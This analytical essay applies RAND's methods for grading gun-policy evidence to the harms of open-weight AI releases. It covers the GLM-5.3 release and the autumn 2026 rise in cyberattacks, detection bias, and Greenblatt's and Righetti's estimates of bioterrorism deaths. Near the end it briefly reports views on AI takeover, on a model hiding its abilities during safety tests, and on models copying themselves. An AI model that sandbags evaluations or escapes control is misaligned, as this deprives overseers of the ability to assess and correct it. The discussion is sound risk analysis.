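The main conclusions in the first edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, March 2018) include nothing about right-to-carry laws. By the third edition, RAND had raised its rating to "supportive", the top rating, for the conclusion that these laws increase firearm violence (RAND, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). Only two of the other 17 types of policy had any conclusion with that rating: laws on storing guns away from children, and stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force without first trying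 to retreat.

The fifth and last scheduled edition came out in January 2026. It draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. The studies date from 1995 to 2024, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. RAND (2026) says the new edition gives more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a permit to buy a gun, may reduce homicides. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, said many areas still lack rigorous research.

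The gaps in research affect one side of the gun debate more than the other. In 2018 Morral and colleagues found almost no usable research on four of the outcomes they examined, three of which particularly concerned gun owners or the gun industry. They called for more work on outcomes such as defensive gun use and hunting. If researchers measure deaths but not what gun owners gain or lose, the policies with good evidence will mostly be those that affect deaths.

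RAND's scale also relies on counting significant results, which RAND's own simulations showed to be unreliable. Requiring two independent data sets for the top rating helps, but two data sets on the same states and years can reflect the same local crime waves. The rise in the rating for right-to-carry laws is good evidence about the direction of their effect, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure, such as Donohue's 14 percent.

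### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

The National Academies committee found no credible evidence in 2004 that right-to-carry laws raised or lowered violent crime. Each side can cite only the half of this finding that suits it, opponents to claim that the laws don't reduce crime and supporters to claim that they don't increase it, but the committee reached neither conclusion.

The less power a study has, the less we learn when it finds no effect. Suppose that half of 100 laws change the number of gun deaths and half do nothing, and that researchers test each law once with 10 percent power and a 5 percent rate of false positives. On average, they will find significant effects for 5 of the laws that have an effect and 2.5 of those that don't. The other 92.5 laws will show no significant effect, but 45 of them do have one. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that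 a law has an effect only from 50 percent to 49 percent. With 80 percent power, it would lower the chance to 17 percent, which would be real evidence that the law does nothing.

Even a weak study can count against a large effect, because large effects are easier to detect than small ones. In a 2022 brief, the Manhattan Institute argued that if either side of the gun debate were right, right-to-carry laws should have produced sizable shifts in crime. Failing to find such shifts would be a fair reason to doubt the most dramatic claims, but it would not rule out a 3 percent change in gun deaths, which would still mean about 1,000 deaths a year.

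Advocates have also stretched RAND's ratings. NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, accepted that RAND had moderate evidence for background checks by gun dealers, but pointed out that federal law already required these. It then reported that the evidence on whether checks on private sales affect gun homicides was inconclusive. This was accurate, but readers of an argument against new laws could easily take it to mean that such checks don't work. Five years later, RAND had moderate evidence that they reduce total homicides. On the other side, a Newsday opinion article said RAND had concluded that laws on children's access to guns "are effective", but left out RAND's caution that even its best evidence is limited.

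Research on permitless carry is a more recent example. Parker notes that earlier studies found no effect or mixed effects, but covered single states or early adopters, or used yearly data that may miss short-term changes. Her monthly data showed a rise in violent crime.

### Using the four approaches for open AI releases

Averaging across models is the least useful of the four for AI at present. In the simple model of attackers and defenders, different assumptions gave net effects of −300, +300, +300 and +200 break-ins in the first year. These average +125 only if each set of assumptions counts equally. Durlauf and colleagues could adjust their weights to fit 22 years of crime data, whereas an analyst of AI releases would mostly be averaging opinions. Publishing all the estimates and showing which assumption changes the sign is more informative.

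Analysts can already use bounds. Suppose again that serious break-ins rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a month after a release, and that they would have reached between 1,100 and 1,400 without it. The release's effect was then between −100 and +200 break-ins a month. That range rules out a claim that the release added 500 a month, and better forecasts would narrow it.

An analyst can test an estimation method by simulation wherever someone has kept a consistent monthly count of attacks. The analyst would pick past months at random, pretend that an AI model was released in each, and see how often the method shows an effect. The analyst would then add a known increase to the months after each pretend release and see how often the method detects it.

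Suppose, for a rough calculation, that attacks average 1,000 a month and typically vary by 150 around their trend. If the months are independent, the six-month average typically varies by about 150 ÷ √6 = 61. For such a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the release would need to add about 170 attacks a month, or 17 percent. If it added 10 percent, the chance of a significant result would be less than 40 percent. The real chance would probably be lower, because bad months tend to cluster and the trend itself is uncertain. Schell and colleagues see little value in analysing a state law until at least three states have it, and a worldwide release provides only one case. So if attacks don't visibly rise after a release, that is weak evidence that the release was harmless.

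Anyone could also grade the AI literature today. If RAND's rules applied to it, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI models help novices complete laboratory work on viruses | Hong's trial, with an uncertain main result | Inconclusive |
| AI models help novices answer biology questions on a computer | Zhang's comparison, with a large and significant effect | Limited, or supportive if it counts as a rigorous experiment |
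| Publishing a model's weights adds or prevents break-ins | Counts of attacks or repairs without a comparison group | No studies |

The best-supported claim is about answering questions, which is only an indirect measure of harm. Both biology studies measure what AI models add beyond the internet, not what open weights add beyond existing models. A single grade for "the risks of open models" would hide both limitations. A fair system would rate each outcome separately, state its baseline, and include protective benefits as outcomes from the start, so that they don't end up as poorly studied as defensive gun use.

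The raters would also have to publish their inclusion rules before seeing the results. Tests of a model's abilities could support a rating for what the model can do, but not for how much harm people do with it. Several analyses of one company's incident reports should count as one data set. Each study that finds no effect should include an estimate of the smallest effect it could have detected, so that readers can tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one.

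Finally, each rating would need a date and a level of capability. RAND took about five years to move from no headline conclusion on right-to-carry laws to its highest rating, but the laws stayed much the same in that time. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. About two and a half years later, GLM-5.3 was writing working attacks on Firefox. Raters could infer little about GLM-5.3 from a rating of 2024's open models, so they would need to review their conclusions whenever a much more capable model appeared.

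## Reading the record after a release: GLM-5.3 and the attacks of autumn 2026

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026, and by late autumn security agencies and companies were reporting a rise in cyberattacks. The release is therefore a good case for checking forecasts about open models against what happened. But regulators and security firms keep the available counts for other purposes, and several other things changed in the same months.

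### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of selling it. Three weeks later, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Security researchers were already worried that this model made advanced hacking much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3 and let selected security partners test it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* reports that three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a preview of what typical attackers would be able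 to do within months. After two weeks of testing, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

In October so many critical software flaws became public that people began calling the month "Black October". On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September.

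### What each count measures

The NCSC called the increase "a marked rise", but press accounts of its post give no figure. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of their systems.

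The date of the rise is not certain. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, however, the NCSC dated the rise to September.

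All three statements can be true, because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays the same. If criminals still carry out 1,000 attacks a month but the number using AI rises from 50 to 200, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the harm has not increased unless those attacks do more damage than the ones they replaced.

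Japan has monthly figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports of unauthorised access for September. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, gives 830 for the first 16 days of October. The rate rose from about 10 a day to about 52, far too large an increase to be due to chance.

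However, the commission counts reports, not attacks. If criminals break into a cloud provider that holds data for 200 companies, one attack can produce 200 reports. *Double Trouble* notes that such incidents are becoming more common. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some attacks.

Reports in Japan were already rising before GLM-5.3 came out. They passed 200 a month in July, when Z.ai's strongest model was still GLM-5.2. If they grew every month from July to September, the published totals imply an average of at least 119 a month from April to June, compared with 105 a month in the previous fiscal year. An analyst who compared October only with September would miss this growth.

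Counts of leaked records are even harder to interpret, because a few large breaches can multiply the number of records even if the number of attacks barely changes. MM Research Institute found that attacks on Japanese companies exposed 460 million records in October and November, 70 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026). A single breach, at an email delivery service, exposed 81 million addresses, about 12 percent of the total for the first 11 months of the year.

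Security firms see the victims who ask for help. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 such firms, which reported increases in breaches of 30 to 100 percent. Some had too few staff to accept every client. A victim turned away by one firm will probably call another, so if the firms count enquiries, they may count some victims twice.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

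By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws and that this share has stayed stable.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even when the share stays the same. If the 1.4 percent share applies to both totals, attackers exploited about 670 flaws from the 2025 total and about 1,400, or twice as many, from the 2026 total.

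Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and their exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. The number recorded is growing partly because more organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws. If they registered 10,000 minor flaws that no criminal would bother with, the exploited share would fall even though attackers had not changed their behaviour. A stable share could likewise hide a rise in the exploitation of serious flaws.

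The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities is incomplete too. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours of their being assigned identifiers. The government's list included none of OpenEMR's flaws, while VulnCheck's list had eight. An analyst using the government's list would have found no evidence that anyone was attacking the program. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, but these came from only 12 internet addresses, so the number of attackers may have been small.

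The monthly number of recorded flaws rose at about the time of the release. Zero Day Clock had 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026, about 7,200 a month, and CVE.ICU had 97,664 by the morning of 14 November. If the two count in the same way, about 16,000 flaws a month became public after August. But the pace through August was already 80 percent above that of 2025. A published flaw also mainly shows that someone was looking for flaws, and that person may well have been a defender.

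### Lambert's argument

Nathan Lambert used the quiet first weeks after the release as a test of earlier warnings. He made the argument on 6 October, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, and Lambert reprinted it when he reconsidered it on 30 October. It has four steps:

1. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, prominent people warned of severe consequences if attackers obtained such a model.
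2. GLM-5.3 has reached the same threshold of capability, and anyone can download it.
3. More than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed.
4. An open-weight Mythos in April would therefore have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration and not "a step change in risk".

He added that people who feared open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, and that they were likely wrong. As examples of the warnings, he later quoted Anthropic, which said the fallout "could be severe", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that "It would be chaos" if attackers had Mythos. He considered Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable.

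The weakest step is using the effects of GLM-5.3's release in August to estimate what releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have done. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have got the model on the same day as those defenders. So even if GLM-5.3 did little damage, an open Mythos Preview could have done much more, and the difference would be the benefit of the defenders' head start.

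A month is also a short time, because criminals need to build tools around a model and choose targets, and victims need to notice the break-in and report it. Most of Japan's 830 reports probably became public only after Lambert wrote his first post.

By 30 October he had seen the October disclosures and reports of a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He gave the theft little weight because hacks have always been common in that industry. He still largely held his view, but admitted that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and thought the damage so far was confined to organisations running large digital products. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating it.

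This correction is fair, and it reveals a problem with calling the warnings falsifiable, since nobody had fixed in advance how many attacks would count as a disaster. One reader can call a fivefold rise in Japanese breach reports an "acceleration" while another calls it a "step change". A testable forecast would need a count, a period and a threshold, such as twice as many break-ins on a fixed set of servers within six months of a release.

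Lambert saw reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. That view was reasonable in October, but it is harder to defend after the Reuters survey, in which some firms had no capacity left.

### How others read the same months

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had judged on 29 September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what attackers could do. They were judging ability from tests, whereas Lambert was judging harm from public reports. Both could be right if few criminals had yet used the ability, or if defenders were stopping most of those who had.

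British officials expected attackers to benefit first. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He thought autonomous defences were too immature to rely on, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise that the NCSC reported two months later fits his forecast. It also fits the forecast Chmura made in April about the same kind of attack, which exploits known flaws that owners have left unpatched. Chmura was responding to a closed model, four months before GLM-5.3 was released.

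Joshua Saxe has argued that AI should help defenders more, but he thinks criminals running open models privately are a bigger danger than Mythos. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he reasons that no single task holds most criminals back, so a model that helps with many tasks could greatly change their work. By this argument, the important date may be June rather than August.

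A writer in Lawfare argues instead that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears dry brush. If he is right, a study that stops in 2026 will include most of the damage but little of the later improvement.

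### Other causes of the same rise

Closed models improved during the same months. In June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was better than GLM-5.3 at simulated attacks, was also in use that autumn. Criminals can reach closed models through illegal resellers, who sell access without the developer's permission. The NCSC said attackers were combining the new frameworks with both cheap open models and access bought from resellers. Press accounts do not report how much of the rise came from each.

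The frameworks may matter more than the model. The NCSC said they worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework receiving the most attention, against the European Commission in October. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said many groups were getting good results with older open models such as DeepSeek's. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, although the attacker had given it only rudimentary instructions.

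Loui's account is evidence that open models help attackers, but it weakens the case against GLM-5.3 in particular. If older models were good enough for these attacks, many of the attacks would have happened without the August release, so they are not part of its marginal risk.

Defenders' search for flaws is another possible cause of the attacks. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in published flaws to AI-assisted searching, and each publication can inform attackers, as the OpenEMR decoys showed. Defenders using only closed models could therefore have led to some of the attacks. Faulty patches can also do harm, and Johnson reports that US policymakers were dealing with outages apparently caused in part by widespread patching.

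Public attack code was also increasing before the release. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that by mid-August VulnCheck had reviewed 87 percent as many published exploits and write-ups as in all of 2025. About 62 percent of the year had passed, so the pace was about 40 percent higher than in 2025. Much of what AI had added to code-sharing sites contained no exploit, so it was useless to attackers.

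Better reporting probably explains less of the rise. Japan's commission released preliminary statistics for the first time, and news coverage may have prompted companies to check their systems. But the commission had received reports the year before too, and more careful reporting is unlikely to have raised the daily rate fivefold within weeks. Reporting could explain more of the rise in attacks labelled "AI-assisted", since investigators who look for signs of AI will find more of them.

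The baseline limits how much harm anyone can attribute to GLM-5.3 even if criminals did use it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is at least as strong, on 4 November. If Moonshot would have done so anyway, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed open-model users' access to this level of ability by only about ten weeks. But those weeks include all of October, so the harm in that period could still have been large.

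### Detection bias

People are more likely to learn about the misuse of a closed model than of an open one. The developer of a closed model may notice the misuse and publish a report, while a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on his own computer sends nothing to Z.ai. If he rents the model from a hosting company, that company might notice the misuse, but only if it keeps records and checks them.

This difference affects which cases become well known. Saxe's two documented examples of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack both come from Anthropic's reports on misuse of its own service. They show that Anthropic was looking for misuse, and we can't infer from them that criminals prefer Claude.

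Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks with closed models and 200 with open ones. If investigators can name the model in 40 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, the public record will show 40 attacks linked to closed models and 10 linked to open ones. A reader would conclude that closed models were four times as dangerous, even though criminals used open ones twice as often.

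According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of early October. Suppose investigators had a 5 percent chance of identifying the model each time it was used in a serious attack. By the same arithmetic, there would be a 36 percent chance of no attribution after 20 such attacks and about a 5 percent chance after 60. The lack of attributions was therefore good evidence against hundreds of serious attacks but poor evidence against a few dozen.

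The opposite bias is also possible. Once a model becomes notorious, investigators may blame it for any unusually fast attack, especially if they can't rule out its use.

### Comparing software that users patch at different speeds

A worldwide release takes away comparison groups, but researchers can replace some of them by comparing different kinds of software. If attackers are using AI to exploit published flaws faster, programs that update themselves within a day should be harmed less than programs whose owners take months to update them. The figures below are invented.

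| Break-ins per 10,000 machines a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software that users patch quickly | 10 | 13 |
| Software that users patch slowly | 20 | 35 |

Better reporting should affect both groups about equally. If it raised each count by 30 percent, break-ins on the slow group would have gone from 20 to 26, so better reporting cannot explain the other 9. Researchers could also divide break-ins by the number of flaws published for each program, to separate faster attacks from more numerous flaws. As with carry laws, they should check that break-ins on the two groups rose and fell together in earlier months.

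The main weakness of this design is that every capable model speeds up attacks, so it can't separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of a resold closed model. Criminals may also switch from well-patched machines to poorly patched ones, which would widen the gap between the two groups without increasing the total number of break-ins. A test more specific to GLM-5.3 would compare programs it could attack in tests, such as Firefox, with programs it could not, such as Chrome. That works only if other models don't succeed and fail on the same programs.

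### Identifying the model after an attack

Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's instructions to the AI, as CrowdStrike evidently did in the Argentine case. They could draw a random sample of incidents, including ones that nobody suspects of involving AI, and try to find out which model, if any, the attacker used in each.

The raw results would need correcting for detection bias. Suppose investigators examine 200 attacks and identify a closed model in 30 and an open one in 10. If they can recognise 60 percent of closed-model attacks but only 10 percent of open-model ones, the true numbers are about 50 and 100. Researchers could estimate these rates by staging attacks with known models on practice networks and asking investigators to identify the model without being told which was used.

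Real criminals may hide their traces better than the people staging the attacks. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly write new malware for each victim, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. The same framework can also run on an open or a closed model, so identifying the framework doesn't show which kind was used. Even a perfect identification only establishes which model the criminal used, and he might have managed just as well with last year's model.

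### Comparing a model with and without attack training

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. A rise in attacks after GLM-5.3 but not after Kimi might suggest that the training material made the difference.

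That comparison would be weak, because criminals who wanted the extra skill could keep using GLM-5.3 after Kimi came out. The removal also undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model, so Kimi still has considerable hacking ability.

A trial with both versions of Kimi would be more informative. If Moonshot still has the version that scored 90.5 percent, researchers could randomly assign either version to security professionals attacking a simulated company and to maintainers repairing real software. This would measure how much the removal hinders defenders as well as attackers. A third group should get the filtered version after someone has tried to train the missing skills back into it, as a criminal might. Like other uplift trials, this one would not measure how many criminals would use the model.

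### Watching what happens when resold access stops

Developers of closed models could help test the reseller explanation. If one developer closed thousands of resold accounts on a single day, attacks that depended on those accounts should fall. A lasting fall would suggest that open models were a poor substitute, while a quick recovery would suggest that criminals had switched to an open model or another reseller.

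Such a study needs daily counts that don't depend on victims, and decoys like VulnCheck's could provide them. But decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet, so they would miss a group that spends weeks on one chosen bank. Also, if the developer closed the accounts because attacks were unusually frequent, attacks might have fallen soon afterwards anyway.

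## Adding rare catastrophes to the estimate

Break-ins are frequent enough for investigators to count and sample, but no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. An analyst who leaves out such an attack for lack of data is treating its probability as zero.

### What ten quiet years can show

If an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would make *n* years without the event only 5 percent likely. This value is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. After ten years without the event, the bound is about 30 percent a year (26 percent by the exact formula), so the record is compatible with an event every three or four years on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent a year would take 3,000 years without the event.

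An event with a 0.1 percent yearly chance will be absent from ten years of data 99 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent yearly chance will be absent 90 percent of the time. If an analyst starts out thinking these two yearly chances are equally likely to be the true one, ten years without an event raise the probability of the lower chance only from 50 to 52 percent. A single event in the first year would raise the probability of the higher chance to 91 percent.

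The rule also assumes that the chance stays constant, so the years before anyone could download a capable model are weak evidence about the years after. Counting only the three months since the release of GLM-5.3, in which no events occurred, gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 events a year, which excludes almost no plausible rate.

Smaller events also give a poor estimate of the average harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills on average. Most were between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore came from events that a short record will almost certainly lack.

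### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In mid-2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that open-weight models with that ability would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over all possible outcomes, and in most years the models would cause no pandemic.

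His two main inputs are the death toll of COVID-19, about 30 million, and the amount by which open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic, "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his total of 100,000. To reach that total with COVID-sized pandemics alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, well above what "somewhat more than 0.1%" suggests.

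Greenblatt does not itemise the rest, but he attributes much of the risk to two features of pandemics and attacks. Pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the average, and a widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. Suppose the models add a 0.15 percent annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people and a 0.02 percent annual chance of one that kills 300 million. These add 45,000 and 60,000 expected deaths a year, or 105,000 in total. More than half of that total comes from an event expected once in 5,000 years, and nobody can check whether that frequency is right.

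Greenblatt's counterfactual is a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons, so his estimate is more useful for judging a rule for all developers than one developer's decision. The total also depends on other defences. He thinks that much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds.

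Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader thought 0.1 percent was too low. Another pointed to a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier collected ideas for cheap and very destructive attacks. That reader argued that terrorists could already use many of these ideas but don't, so few of them seem to want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that such people are rare, but answered that a probability this low requires only a few slightly competent attempts.

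Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. If universities had awarded 10,000 a year for 25 years, the graduates would have lived about 3 million person-years since graduating. If none of them had tried to start an epidemic, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one attempt per million person-years. Righetti's estimate for biologists with laboratory training is 0.3 per million, which is below that bound and so compatible with a record of no attempts.

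A reader of the EA Forum copy of Greenblatt's post compared the figure of 100,000 deaths a year with deaths from all epidemics. Using records since 1900, he calculated an average of 2.36 million epidemic deaths a year, scaled to today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4 percent. Natural epidemics vary so much that no one could detect an increase of this size in the death records.

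### The argument from AI takeover

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. His main concern is that far more capable AI systems may take control from people. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30 percent, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model, study its internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. He thinks this helps them make later systems safer, and that open models make the public more aware of what AI can do.

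Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open access would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that number by only one part in 16,000. The argument will therefore appeal to anyone who shares Greenblatt's view of takeover, but nobody can measure so small an effect or even tell whether it is a reduction or an increase. Greenblatt accepts that open models may also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably be bad. If open access increased expected deaths by one part in 16,000 instead, the release would cause a net 200,000 deaths a year rather than zero.

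He would not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thinks people worried about takeover should not campaign against them either. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or keep themselves running and copy themselves without human help. Open models would also be less beneficial if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed ones.

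Several replies dispute the benefit. One reader found that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest, and research would lose little until small models became dangerous too. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use some fairly large models and would probably use larger ones over time, but he agreed that further open releases might not matter. The objection is serious because his argument depends on the benefit coming from the same models that cause the deaths.

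Other readers thought the releases could make takeover or other disasters more likely. A wave of biological attacks might impair governments' judgement when they most needed it. A state such as North Korea, which probably cannot build a frontier model, might retrain an open one for several dangerous purposes. A model might also hide its abilities during safety tests, and its developer might then release something far more dangerous than intended.

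### Mass shootings and the problem of definition

Greenblatt's comparison with mass shootings is also useful because researchers can count them. Mass shootings are rare and frightening too, but they recur. The Rockefeller Institute's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) records 20 in the United States in 2025, with 36 people killed. But RAND warned in January 2026 that different definitions lead to inconsistent estimates of how often mass shootings happen and whether they are becoming more common.

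To count an incident as a mass shooting, the Gun Violence Archive requires four people killed or injured, while the magazine *Mother Jones* requires three deaths, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2019) compared databases for 2017 in *Describing a "mass shooting"*. Only two of the 425 incidents appeared in all four main databases, according to a later paper, *Husband, father, coward, killer*. Using a common threshold doesn't fully remove the disagreement. *Database discrepancies in understanding the burden of mass shootings* examined five databases for 2013 to 2020 and found that most incidents were missing from at least one, even when it counted only incidents with four or more deaths.

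The choice of definition can also reverse the trend in mass shootings. Suppose that four or more people are shot in 300 incidents one year, and that four or more die in 30 of them. Ten years later there are 360 such incidents, but surgeons save more of the wounded, and four or more people die in only 24. Mass shootings have risen by 20 percent if the definition counts people shot, but fallen by 20 percent if it counts deaths.

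Total deaths may depend less on the definition. The Rockefeller Institute's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* lists 509 shootings and 1,728 deaths from 1966 to December 2025. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 298 shooters and 1,733 murders from 1966 to 2024. The totals may agree partly by chance, but they should be closer than the incident counts because most definitions include the deadliest attacks. Those attacks also make single years misleading. Cato's count averages 29 murders a year but reached 130 in 2017.

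Researchers studying AI-enabled pandemics have no deaths to count, but definitions already affect their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares Righetti's estimate with the median answers from both surveys, using only the experts' answers from the institute's survey.

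| Source | Event | Assumed AI ability | Yearly chance without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Over 10,000 deaths from an attack by one to five people | Helps an extra 10 percent of science graduates make a virus, and helps plan an attack | 0.15%, 1.0% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3%, 1.5% |
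| Parry and colleagues | A human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Makes novices five times as likely to succeed in a laboratory trial | 0.3%, 0.7% |

Righetti sets a death threshold only a tenth as high as the others do, but his probability is lower, partly because he leaves out states, larger groups and accidents. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the researchers disagreed about the same risk.

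### Asking experts

Surveys like these are one substitute for a record of past events, but nobody can score the answers, because a year without an epidemic is likely whether the true risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. The answers also vary more widely than the median shows. In Parry's survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

Parry and colleagues could check one related judgement because they asked the same people to predict the results of Hong's laboratory trial. About 5 percent of novices with AI models completed the core tasks. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, had expected 16 percent, and virologists 40 percent. The groups were small, so it is uncertain which group forecasts better, but knowing the subject clearly did not ensure a good forecast. This result doesn't justify lowering all expert estimates, because most forecasters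 have underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result, 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters may have had good reasons to think the trial mattered little, or their first estimates may not have depended much on any particular evidence.

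The choice of experts also matters. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses one earlier survey because it had very few respondents, who were still students and were chosen for their concern about human extinction.

### Multiplying the steps

Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, instead broke the risk into parts. He estimated how many people could make a virus and avoid being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill. Multiplying these estimates gives 2,000 deaths a year, rising to 14,000 with the AI abilities in the table and no new safeguards. His 90 percent range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

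Righetti's 14,000 is the median of his simulations, not their mean. The mean is much higher than the median when a few results are very large. For example, if there is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is 10,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 500,000, the median is 10,000 but the mean is 59,000. If Righetti's results are roughly log-normal, a lopsided distribution with a long tail of high values, their mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. Much of the gap between his estimate and Greenblatt's 100,000 may therefore come from comparing a median with a mean.

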